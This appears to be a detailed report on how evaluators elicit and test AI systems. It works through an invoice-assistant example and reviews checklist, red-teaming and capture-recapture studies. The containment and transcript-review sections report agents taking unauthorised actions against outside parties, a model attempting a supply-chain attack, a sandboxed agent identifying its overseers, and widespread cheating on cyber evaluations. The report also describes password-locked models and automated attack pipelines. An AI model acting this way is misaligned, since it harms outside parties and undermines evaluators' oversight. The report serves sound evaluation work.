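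That number deserves little weight as a measurement because, according to the audit, the steps behind it change the system being tested as well as the evaluator's choice of conditions. The step that drops the scaffold, which keeps 53% of performance, also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The step that removes the tools, which keeps 69%, also replaces Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. Multiplying the two fractions also assumes that the effects are independent, but Astra's scores show that reasoning effort can matter enormously under one scaffold and hardly at all under another.

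## What does a structured protocol tell the evaluator to do, step by step?

To let another team check a result, an evaluator has to record the conditions that most papers leave out, preferably before testing starts. Four bodies have published guidance on doing this, all of it voluntary and based on practitioners' judgement. METR's elicitation guidelines date from March 2024. AISI summarised its own checklist in July 2025, after spending two months standardising how its teams run elicitation experiments. NIST released AI 800-2, on testing language models with automated benchmarks, as an initial public draft in January 2026, and invited comments until the end of March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in its best-practice document of July 2026. The documents overlap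 a good deal but stress different steps, so a full protocol has to combine them.

In the invoice assistant example, the company asks evaluator A whether staff can rely on the payment dates the assistant gives them. The accounts office gives A 120 past invoices, each with a payment date a clerk has confirmed. A may change the assistant's standing instructions, because the company will adopt any that A finds work better.

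### Objective and construct

A starts by writing down how the result will be used. If the assistant gets at least 80% of the dates right, staff may rely on them, with a clerk still checking each bill before it is paid. METR does the same in its example protocol for dangerous capabilities, where the score determines which precautions a developer must take. METR warns that developers who rewrite an evaluation after crossing a threshold may face intense pressure to build one that gives the answer they want.

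The evaluator next defines the measurement construct, the specific capability that the evaluation is meant to measure. The International Network asks for a working definition, a list of what the evaluation excludes, and separate measurement of any parts. A defines the construct as the share of ordinary supplier invoices for which the assistant gives the right payment date when a member of staff asks once. A will separately record its two parts, reading a date printed on the page and working one out from terms such as "30 days, end of month". A also writes that credit notes are out of scope, so that readers of the report won't think A checked them.

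The kind of study A should run depends on the objective. If the company wanted to know whether staff work faster with the assistant, A would need an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without an AI system. In November 2026, NIST opened for comment a separate draft on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where SI stands for "super intelligence". The objective can also include more than accuracy. Princeton, commenting on the AI 800-2 draft, argued that evaluators should treat consistent behaviour as an objective in its own right. For A, this would mean asking each question several times and reporting how often the answer changes.

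Evaluator A then picks the analysis, another item on AISI's checklist. Here it is a pass rate with a 95% confidence interval. The network recommends preregistering all of this, meaning that colleagues review and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before the evaluators get access to the model. A sends the plan to evaluator B for approval.

### Baseline

A runs the assistant exactly as staff have it now and uses the result as the baseline for every later change. Without this baseline, A could spend a week rewriting the instructions and not know whether the new ones had helped.

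To check the procedure itself, METR has evaluators apply all of it to a reference model whose abilities they already know (in 2024 it suggested GPT-4) and see whether the score is plausible. METR also proposed a harder check with a password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a certain password. If the evaluators' elicitation is good enough, the lock should make no difference to the final score. METR didn't think this check needed to be a firm requirement.

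### Authorisation and containment

Several evaluations went wrong in 2026 for reasons unrelated to prompts or scoring. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner, test machines were connected to the internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The source is TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga. He counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by four laboratories between July and October, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half reached an outside party.

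Government evaluators had the same trouble. AISI reported that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. Better elicitation would not have prevented any of this and may even raise the risk, since techniques that bring out a model's full ability also bring out its ability to find a gap in the test environment.

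In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, ten voluntary practices for such incidents, written mainly for organisations that run highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The advice for the period before a run is the part that belongs in an elicitation protocol. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, use infrastructure once and discard it, and route network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they should also expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently, and start only when leadership is satisfied with a written risk assessment. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary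 SI incident practices* adds that operators should attack their own controls before relying on them. After an incident, they should confirm that the monitors, the list of permitted destinations and the shutdown mechanism all work before restarting any agent.

An invoice assistant needs a much smaller version of this. A's pre-run check could have five questions:

- Which systems can the assistant read, change or send messages through during the test, and has the owner of each one agreed?
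- Are the invoices and the ledger copies, with suppliers' bank details removed?
- Does an attempt to reach an outside address from the test machine fail? A tries it, because a settings page can be wrong.
- Do the assistant's instructions describe the test environment truthfully?
- Who can stop the run, and has that person tried doing so?

The agencies' practices may leave a gap here. According to the TechRadar piece, they list the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network as layers to monitor, but omit accounts and access tokens. If the assistant can send email from the accounts department's mailbox, it does so with a token, and A should issue a temporary one for the test. The agencies' definition of a control incident also excludes actions prompted by an attacker. If hidden text in an invoice led the assistant to change a supplier's bank details, the change would fall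 outside that definition but would damage a live ledger just as much as an unprompted one.

Containment also includes limiting what the agent can find out. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

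### Data split and pilot

A also has to divide the 120 invoices before trying anything out, because tuning consists largely of keeping whatever scored best, and the best score is partly luck. Suppose A tries 20 sets of instructions, each of which would get 60% of invoices right in the long run. On 87 invoices, chance spreads the scores with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 87), or about 5 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average nearly two standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring set would get about 70% without being any better than the rest. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because all 20 sets are tested on the same invoices and their scores partly rise and fall together. Scoring the chosen set on fresh invoices removes the inflation.

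The International Network therefore recommends three sets with no items in common, a scheme it takes from AISI:

| Set | Use | Recommended size | A's invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Trying things by hand and reading the answers | 2 to 5 items | 4 |
| Tuning | Comparing prompts, settings and tools | 70–80% | 87 |
| Evaluation | The final score only | 20–30% | 29 |

The evaluator should not look at the evaluation set during tuning. The network calls tuning on the same data that produces the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of items available for exploring and tuning is usually what matters. With 1,200 invoices, A could keep 87 for tuning and reserve most of the rest for the final score, making it far more precise.

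A random split can still leak if the same 15 suppliers appear in both sets. Instructions that A has tuned to their layouts will do well on the final 29 invoices but may fail on a new supplier's. AISI's checklist covers both leakage and differences between tuning data and test data. If the company takes on new suppliers often, A should put all the invoices from some suppliers in the evaluation set.

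Some evaluators go further and keep the final test data private. METR suggested tuning on the public part of its task collection and testing on the unpublished part. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on data kept from developers and out of their training runs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

A runs the pilot on the four exploratory invoices, reads everything the assistant writes, and finds that the scoring program has marked "14 March" as wrong because the answer key has "14/03". The network advises alternating small debugging runs with larger ones until the set-up works, and labelling the logs so that nobody later mistakes a debugging run for a result. It also suggests using the exploratory items to compare the model with its developer's published scores, since a large discrepancy may mean the provider is serving a degraded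 copy. No published score exists for this company's invoices, so A would have to run a few items from a public benchmark instead.

### Elicitation rounds

A runs the 87 tuning invoices with the company's current settings, and 52 pass (60%). A reads the 35 failures, groups them by cause, tries a remedy, reruns the set, and repeats. The network wants evaluators to record what they changed in each round, why, and what effect it had. AISI has its researchers report negative results too, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

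METR's guidelines provide a way to decide which failures deserve a remedy. They sort failures into three classes:

| Class | Meaning | During tuning | In the final run | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Unrelated to underlying ability; a small fix works on nearly all tasks | Fix or patch all of them | Fix and re-run, patch and continue, or count as a success | The assistant replies that it can't open attachments, although it can |
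| Real | No obvious fix, and unclear whether more effort would help | Make a good-faith attempt to improve them | Leave as failures | It misreads handwritten corrections on scans |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix here could do harm on other tasks | Find a reasonable fix, or decide to patch the failure wherever it occurs | Leave as failures, unless the evaluator chose to patch | Told to prefer handwritten dates, it takes a clerk's note of a phone call for the payment date |

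METR considers a fault spurious if it recurs in the same direction and attentive people without special expertise can spot and correct it. An assistant that always reads 03/04 as March 4 has a spurious fault, while one whose dates are sometimes a week early and sometimes a week late probably has a real one. Facts missing from the prompt, such as today's date, can also cause spurious faults if one sentence would supply them for every task.

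Tradeoffs are awkward because a fix can succeed on the tuning set for the wrong reason. The instruction about handwritten dates would raise A's score if the 87 invoices happened to include many corrections and few scribbled notes. The only protection is the final run, where more of those notes may appear.

How much effort is enough depends on whom the evaluator is imitating. AISI uses elicitation to model malicious actors with different skills, expertise and computing power, so a test for a lone amateur would take much less effort than one for a well-funded group. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers whose models may pose systemic risk should use state-of-the-art elicitation in their risk evaluations and keep the risk of under-elicitation low. Those evaluations must also demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the network notes.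 These EU requirements do not apply to a wholesaler testing an invoice assistant.

### Stopping rules

The network's document has no rule for when to stop tuning, but METR's guidelines have one. The evaluator must first have dealt with every spurious failure, and with either all the major types of failure or, if new types keep appearing after fixes, the five biggest causes.

A's 35 failures consist of 9 false claims that the attachment won't open, 8 dates in the American order, 7 unread second pages, 5 miscounted "end of month" terms, 3 handwritten corrections and 3 one-off problems. After A has worked on the first five causes, the assistant passes 71 of the 87 invoices (82%), and some of the remaining failures are kinds A had not seen before. Under METR's rule, A may stop.

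The number five is a convention, and the result depends on how finely the evaluator divides the causes. B might group the American dates and the miscounted terms together as "date errors", and would then have to work on one more cause before stopping. METR also has a broader test: whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score. This is closer to what people want to know, but it is harder to apply because A must guess what improvements another team would find.

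Evaluators also need a rule for how many final runs to make. In METR's example, a developer must be 95% confident that a model is below a danger threshold. If the confidence interval still includes the threshold after one pass through the tasks, the developer either runs all the tasks again or treats the model as above it. Each extra look at the data is another chance for the model to pass by luck, so METR asks for a correction for early stopping. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data gives about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. Testing at the 1% level each time keeps the total within 5%, but requires more runs. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

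Each attempt also needs a limit. METR recommended a computing budget of at least twice what a person would be paid to do the task. The models in the network's joint exercise gained almost nothing from a bigger budget, but AISI found in 2026 that raising the limits on agents changes their measured capability and even the apparent rate of progress at the frontier. A limit that was generous for last year's model may therefore understate what this year's can do. The limit matters little for one-question invoice tasks, though A should still record it.

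### The final run

A freezes the set-up, including the model version, provider, instructions, reasoning effort and scoring program, then runs the system on the 29 evaluation invoices. Eighteen pass (62%).

That score is 20 points below the 82% from tuning. METR lists a much higher score on the tuning tasks as a sign that the evaluator has overfitted, meaning fitted the set-up to the peculiarities of those tasks. Before drawing that conclusion, A reads the 11 failures and finds that five of the answers break off mid-sentence. The provider was slow that day, and A's test program cut off any answer after 60 seconds. The program that staff use has no such limit. A removes the limit and reruns those five invoices. All five pass, so the score becomes 23 out of 29, or 79%, and most of the apparent overfitting disappears.

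With so few invoices, neither score is precise. The 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) is about 44% to 77% for 18 passes and about 62% to 90% for 23. The second interval extends well to either side of the company's 80% threshold. Four times as many final invoices would cut the interval's width roughly in half. Running the same 29 invoices several times would show how much the assistant's answers vary, but would not make up for the small sample. Both the network and METR report that answers vary even with the randomness setting at zero.

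METR's guidelines permit the repair A has just made, since they let evaluators fix spurious failures, but not real ones, that turn up in the final run. This is strictly compatible with the network's rule against looking at the evaluation set during tuning, because that rule covers only the tuning period, and the network lets evaluators who find a fault re-run the affected part and record what they did. Repairs become a problem when they change how the evaluator elicits the system. If A had reworded the assistant's instructions after seeing the 11 failures, the 29 invoices would have become tuning data, and A would have needed new ones to get an honest score.

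Whether a repair is defensible depends on what the evaluation is for:

- When the aim is an upper bound on a dangerous capability, METR's permission makes sense even for faults in the system itself. Someone with bad intentions would remove an easy obstacle, and a score that counts it as a lasting limit gives false reassurance.
- When the aim is typical performance, the evaluator should repair only the testing equipment. If the time limit had been in the office software, staff would have met the same broken answers, and 62% would have been the right figure for the system as deployed.
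- When the aim is to compare two systems, the network's stricter approach is safer. An evaluator who knows one system better will find more of its failures spurious, and the repairs will then favour it.

A successful second attempt is also weak evidence that a failure was spurious. Suppose the time limit had played no part, and the 11 failures had all been invoices that the assistant gets right half the time. Running them again would have turned five or six into passes even though nothing had been fixed. Re-running just the failures can only raise the score. So before re-running an invoice, A has to decide from the transcript that the failure was spurious and write down the reason. A should also report the scores from before and after the re-runs.

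METR worried about developers who want a dangerous model to look weak, so its guidelines say that discretion over which runs to repeat should not be used to lower the score. A company that sells invoice assistants would instead be tempted to raise its product's score, so a protocol for testing that product should put the tightest limits on corrections that raise the score.

The protocol should also fix in advance how to combine scores, especially if the tasks vary in difficulty. METR's 2024 example sorts tasks into levels, where level L holds tasks that take a person between 4ᴸ and 4ᴸ⁺¹ minutes. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds up the averages and converts the sum S into a length of time, H = 4ˢ / 60 hours. Success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and 0% on all higher levels, add up to about 3.3, which gives 1.7 hours. Every level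 carries the same weight, so adding a dozen easy tasks doesn't by itself raise the result. METR had not tested whether this measure rises smoothly as models improve.

### Transcript review and cheating

METR asks evaluators to read every final run that got less than full marks and work out why it failed. This review catches faults like A's time limit, but it misses cheating in runs that got full marks. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

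In late 2025 CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described how it looks for cheating. Reading every transcript by hand takes too long and spot checks miss rare behaviour, so it has language models read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones. It first had the models flag too much, such as any internet search, because people can discard false alarms but won't see cases that go unflagged. When the models disagreed, CAISI took this as a sign that its criteria were unclear and rewrote them. The models did markedly better once they had each task's intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. CAISI reports these improvements from practice and gives no figures. The network adds that evaluators should check such models against human labels on a representative sample.

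CAISI also found fault with its own instructions. In one hacking test, it had told models not to look up any additional information about a software flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code and inspect it. The new rule allows this but forbids looking up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline and lets models in cyber evaluations install software packages and visit listed sites. It recommends that evaluators state exactly which rules they will enforce and then enforce them, if necessary by using a model to mark any violation as a failure.

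The invoice test needs a rule of this kind because the copied ledger has a column of payment dates that clerks entered by hand, and the assistant could look there instead of reading the invoice. That would be sensible in the office, but staff will mostly ask about new invoices, which have no entry yet. Before the pilot, A should either delete the column or write a rule against using it. Otherwise A and B could disagree about whether using it is cheating and score the same transcript differently, as could happen with METR's runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

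Some problems show up only in the pattern of scores. METR's warning signs include failures on easy tasks, successes on very hard ones, and wide swings between attempts at the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The cause could be an ambiguous instruction, a crash or a task that rewards a lucky guess. If a model remarks that it is being tested, the network asks evaluators to report the remark and discuss its effect. The network also cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

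### Report and attestation

A's report gives both scores with their intervals, the settings, the size of each set and how A divided the invoices, the changes A tried and dropped, and the reason for each of the 11 failures. The network also wants evaluators to keep full logs, including those of any model that did the scoring, because a summary score can't be checked without them. CAISI encourages evaluators to share transcripts, or at least those for a sample of tasks. It learned from other teams' published transcripts that they had run a well-known coding benchmark without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it.

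METR's guidelines end with an attestation, in which the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the system's performance dramatically and that any safety margin they have added is large enough. They needn't rule out every possible trick, only known approaches that would predictably bring large gains. A reviewer could use the transcripts to check in an afternoon that the evaluators followed the procedure, for instance that each remaining failure was real, a tradeoff, or of a kind that had not come up in tuning. Checking whether the declaration is true is harder, because another team has to try later to get better performance from the system.

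In A's case, the attestation might read: "We know of no simple change that would raise the assistant's score by many points. We have not tested credit notes. After we fixed a fault in our own test program, the assistant was right on 79% of these 29 invoices. We cannot tell whether it meets the 80% threshold." The company would then have to collect more invoices or keep the clerk.

### Evidence that the checklists work

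None of the four bodies reports measuring how its guidance affects results. AISI wrote its checklist to make experiments more reproducible and comparable, but its summary describes no trial comparing teams with and without it. The network presents its document as drawn from its members' work. According to NIST, the AI 800-2 draft reflects both experience evaluating models with US companies and continuing measurement research. NIST asked commenters which of the draft's practices were established and which were only emerging.

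METR was the most candid, calling its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It explained that it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that its classes of failure are natural groups. The guidelines also leave out the score that a reference model should get, which METR planned to add after a full trial run.

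## Do lists of capabilities help testers miss less?

Lists of what to test have a better record than those procedural checklists because at least one has been tested in a controlled trial. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models that do a single job, such as judging whether a tweet is positive or negative. The paper also compared testers who had CheckList's list of capabilities with testers who did not.

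### How a test grid works

CheckList arranges tests in a grid, with a row for each language skill that most tasks require. The researchers suggest ten: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and opposites), robustness to typos, named entities (such as people and places), fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (who "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. They call the list a starting point and ask testers to add rows for their own task.

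The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers, all aimed at one behaviour.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same.
- A directional expectation test changes something that should matter and checks that the output moves the right way.

Here is part of the grid for Google's sentiment analysis service as it was in late 2019. The figures are failure rates.

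| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8% | not applicable |
| Negation | 76.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

The researchers filled the cell for negation and minimum functionality by writing a template, "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and a list of words for each slot. A program then produced every combination, such as "I didn't love the food", all of which should count as negative. Five negations, ten verbs and eight things would give 400 sentences. The service got about three quarters of the test sentences wrong. The 20.8% in the named-entity row means that swapping one place name for another changed the verdict on about a fifth of the tweets.

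Invariance and directional tests need no answer key, so they suit evaluator A, who has only 120 invoices with confirmed payment dates. Suppose A adds a row for payment terms. For a minimum functionality test, A could use an invoice dated 14 March with terms of 30 days, for which the assistant should answer 13 April. For an invariance test, A would change the supplier's name, and the answer should stay the same. For a directional test, A would change "30 days" to "60 days", and the answer should move 30 days later. A can run the last two tests on any invoice in the archive, but they check only consistency, so an assistant that always misreads the invoice date by a week would pass both.

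A grid can expose limits that an average hides. BERT, a research model, correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences containing a negation in a standard test set, but it failed 74% of the cases that Ribeiro and colleagues modeled on the pattern of "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." Passing the tests in one cell, however, proves little. The commercial services all passed a simple fairness test by rating sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, and the researchers concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

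### The CheckList trial

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people, eight from industry and ten from universities, all with at least intermediate experience in the field. Each had two hours, including instructions, to test a version of BERT that decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. Only one had worked on this task before. The researchers asked all 18 to write tests that explored different capabilities of the model and, to save time, to write only minimum functionality tests. Six people got only this request, six also got short descriptions of the ten capabilities, and six got the descriptions plus a tool for writing templates and filling their slots.

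| Average per tester | No list | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 ± 0.7 | 7.5 ± 1.9 | 7.8 ± 1.1 |
| Total severity of findings | 10.8 ± 3.8 | 21.7 ± 5.7 | 23.7 ± 4.2 |
| Notable bugs | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |

A notable bug is a test whose failures the tester rated at least 3 out of 5, where 3 means worth investigating and 5 means that nobody should deploy a model with this bug. Most of the gain came with the list (3.3 extra bugs, compared with 0.7 for the templates). If the ± figures are standard deviations, the gain with the list is nearly four standard errors and the gain with the templates is less than one.

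The list seems to have helped mainly by sending testers to more areas, rather than by making them better at finding faults in each one. Dividing the average number of notable bugs by the average number of capabilities covered gives about 0.7 bugs per capability without the list, 0.7 with it, and 0.8 with the list and templates. Between them, the six unaided testers looked at robustness, vocabulary and taxonomy, with a few tests of semantic roles. None of them tested negation, time or coreference, where the model was weak.

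The templates probably mattered more than one would guess from the bug count. With five cases, a tester has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of missing a weakness that causes failures in one case in five. With 198 cases the chance is practically zero, though sentences from one template are similar, so they provide less information than 198 separate ones would. The researchers noticed that testers without templates often tried the right idea but missed the bug because their cases weren't varied enough.

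The trial shows that testers with a list found more bugs, but not what share of the model's weaknesses they still missed, because nobody knew how many there were. The groups were small, and the number of notable bugs varied at least as much among testers given only the list as among those without it. Two tests that exposed the same weakness counted as two bugs. Testers rated the severity of their own findings, though another person who had written no tests re-rated them and reached nearly the same totals. The measure of capabilities covered also somewhat favours the list, because the researchers sorted the tests by capability afterwards, and testers who had read the list's headings would naturally write tests that fitted them.

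The largest doubt is whether a list of capabilities would help as much with a stronger model. BERT in 2020 failed so many elementary tests that checking one more capability was likely to reveal a bug. A stronger system would pass the tests for most capabilities, so the same list might add few bugs to an evaluator's report, although the passing results would still help the company judge where it can rely on the system.

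Ribeiro and colleagues also tried CheckList on people who already tested thoroughly. They spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment service, which had in-house benchmarks for negation and emojis and had received years of customer complaints. Without seeing the researchers' tests, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20. It found many new bugs and suggested additions to the list, such as sentiment that depends on an unstated expectation ("There was no air conditioning"). The study covered only one team, and the researchers helped with the programming. There was also no comparison group, so five hours of work with any method might have found new bugs.

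### Later trials, with language models on both sides

Other researchers soon adapted CheckList. *AutoTestForge* (2025), a paper on an automated testing framework, lists versions for machine translation, hate-speech detection, clinical text and 12 languages, and methods that use a language model to help write the tests. These studies show that the grid is convenient in many settings, but they don't compare testers who have it with testers who don't.

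Research on human testers moved to tools in which a language model suggests test cases and the tester keeps the useful ones. The best known, AdaTest (2022), made its users five to ten times more effective at identifying bugs, according to *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey of ways to evaluate generated text. But the AdaTest studies gave testers a specific topic and some starting tests, so they measured how fast people find bugs in an area already chosen for them.

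Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, left more of the choice to the tester. Six practitioners each spent 30 minutes testing one of two commercial systems. Three tested a sentiment classifier for bias about identity, using an auditing tool that already contained 13 topics such as age, ability and body type. The other three tested a question-answering bot built on GPT-3 and were given two example failures but no topics. The testers with the 13 topics did no open exploration, and each picked a topic from the list and looked for failures in it. The bot's testers began with whatever came to mind. One saw a child's mathematics textbook nearby and asked the bot simple sums.

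On average, testers with the 13 topics recorded 27.6 failures and created 3.3 topics of their own, while testers without them recorded 19.6 failures and created 5.6 topics. The list may have sped testers up and narrowed their view, but the pattern could also arise if sentiment classifiers are easier to catch out than question-answering bots. Three people on each task are too few to tell these explanations apart, and Rastogi and colleagues did not set out to compare them.

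*Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) provides a better test of how a list affects breadth. Its tool, Weaver, produces a list for whatever the tester wants to examine. The tester types a concept, such as "climate change", and a language model names related concepts using 25 fixed relations, such as kinds of the thing, motives for it and where it occurs. Weaver then shows about ten that are relevant but different from one another, and the tester can expand any of them.

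Twenty graduate students used Weaver, which suggests what to test, to examine how ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) judges whether a text supports or opposes feminism or action on climate change. Each student spent 30 minutes testing one subject with Weaver and 30 minutes testing the other without it, and the researchers balanced the order. A language model suggested test cases in both conditions, so the only difference was whether students also received Weaver's suggestions of what to test. With Weaver, students identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and their concepts fell into 47.7% more distinct clusters. Without it, they increasingly refined their earlier ideas.

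However, the students found about 11 failing cases in either condition. Yang and colleagues expect that longer sessions would have favoured Weaver, because testers without it would run out of ideas, but the experiment was too short to show this. The count is also an incomplete measure of what testers missed, because a tester who finds eleven failures on one concept gets the same total as a tester who finds one on each of eleven concepts, although the second has learned far more about where the system fails. CheckList's count of failing tests is closer to the number of limits found, which may partly explain why its list seemed to have a larger effect.

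Both experiments with 2023-style tools used systems much weaker than the current leading models. Nobody appears to have repeated the CheckList trial with people testing a 2026 system, so the claim that a list helps evaluators of current systems miss less depends on results from weaker systems still holding.

### Instructions drawn from a grid

A list leaves each tester free to pick the easy rows. STAR, a method from Google DeepMind, takes that choice away. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, gave human red teamers instructions that a program had assembled at random from up to five parameters:

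- a rule in the model's safety policy that the red teamer should get it to break
- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- a kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the red teamer chose before starting
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target

In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model under such instructions. Because the program draws the combinations at random, it works like an experiment that varies every parameter at once, and the researchers could later check which combinations had caused trouble. The model was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped output about some combinations of race and gender, especially certain groups of non-white women, although neither race nor gender made a difference on its own. A tester who checked races and genders separately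 would have missed this.

Broader testing takes more conversations. Weidinger and colleagues point out that reliable results for every combination of two parameters require a sample that grows with the product of the number of values each can take. If A wanted ten questions for every combination of four kinds of document, five kinds of question and three styles of asking, A would need 600 questions.

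To see whether the instructions had spread the testers' attention, the researchers compared about 4,000 STAR conversations with similar samples from two earlier exercises with looser instructions, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. They added a sample of real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Software mapped all the conversations by similarity of content and divided the map into 20 clusters.

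The three largest clusters held 56% of conversations for STAR, 52% for Anthropic and 42% for DEF CON. By this rough measure, STAR did not spread testers more evenly than open instructions did. Its conversations concentrated on gender bias, racism and medical matters, which its instructions had targeted. Conversations in the earlier exercises concentrated in areas nobody had particularly targeted, such as requests for help with malicious acts and attempts to extract passwords. STAR's parameters therefore gave the organisers control over where testers looked, which is useful if the organisers know which areas to test.

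About 30% of the real conversations that users had flagged concerned ordinary advice and recommendations, which made up 1.3% of STAR's conversations and under 1% of each earlier exercise. Another 13% concerned images and software, which were absent from STAR's conversations, partly because its red teamers couldn't upload files. Flagged conversations are a skewed sample of what goes wrong, but these figures are hard to read as evidence that the parameters covered what users run into. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three exercises fully overlaps with real use, and that they compared existing datasets rather than varying the instructions in an experiment. The three exercises also used different people and models, at different times.

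### Does the wording of the brief change what testers find?

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed along 13 dimensions. Some exercises gave people little instruction beyond making the AI behave badly, while others named a risk and supplied a taxonomy of its subtypes. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Even when two exercises look for the same kind of harm in the same system, their instructions may have almost nothing in common.

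The experiment used 45 briefs, made by rewriting five real briefs for human red teamers to name each of three harms at each of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broad version named the whole domain, the middle version named loss of life, and the narrow version added instructions for making a particular poison.

The simulated testers were language models. A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attack prompts under each brief, and an automatic procedure refined them against five open-weight target models. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. After the researchers dropped invalid responses, 20,812 attempts remained. The table shows the share that succeeded.

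| Harm named in the brief | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Narrower briefs lowered the success rate for two harms, but for the third the rate was highest under the narrowest brief. The differences were statistically significant but mostly a few percentage points, though larger for some target models. Against GLM-5.2, a more heavily guarded model, physical-harm attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time under the broad brief and about 5% under the two narrower briefs, probably because the model recognised and refused explicit requests.

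Other features of the brief were associated with differences of similar or larger size. Attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time when the brief included worked examples and 14.4% when it did not. Briefs that defined the harm did worse than those that did not. These comparisons are observational, because the researchers did not assign the features, which came with the five original briefs. The apparent advantage of examples may therefore be due to other differences between the briefs.

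Feffer and colleagues conclude that the designers of an exercise largely decide what it covers. That seems logical, since testers given a brief about poisons will report on poisons. But their experiment measured how often attacks succeed, not how many different kinds of harm each brief brought to light, so it cannot show whether narrow instructions cause omissions. The large number of attempts also makes the results look more precise than they are, because the experiment used 45 briefs derived from only five originals.

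We don't know whether people would react the same way. Language models don't get bored or think of a mathematics textbook because one is on the table, and Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace studies with human participants. But the finding applies directly to evaluators who use automated testers, and they should publish the brief along with the results.

### Estimating what nobody has found

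All these studies count what testers found, but a report usually gives no sign of what they missed. Software security offers an illustration, because the number of flaws in a file can be known in advance. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) reports how well language models find flaws in code files that contain one, three, five or nine of them. One model, a version of Qwen2.5, found 70% of the flaws in C files with a single flaw but only 15% in files with nine, or a little over one flaw per file. Everything it reported was a real flaw, so someone reading its report on a file with nine flaws would have seen accurate findings and no hint that most of the flaws were missing. Models in general found three or four of the nine.

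An evaluator of a deployed AI system has no answer key of this kind. But two evaluators who work separately can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many limits they both missed. Ecologists use this technique, called capture–recapture, to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what fraction of a second catch is marked.

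Suppose A finds 12 functional limits in the invoice assistant and B finds 10, of which four are also on A's list. B has caught four of A's 12, or one third. If B catches a third of all limits, then B's ten must be a third of the total:

N ≈ (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

A and B together have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different limits, so about 12 remain unfound. The company may have thought that 18 findings meant the testing was thorough.

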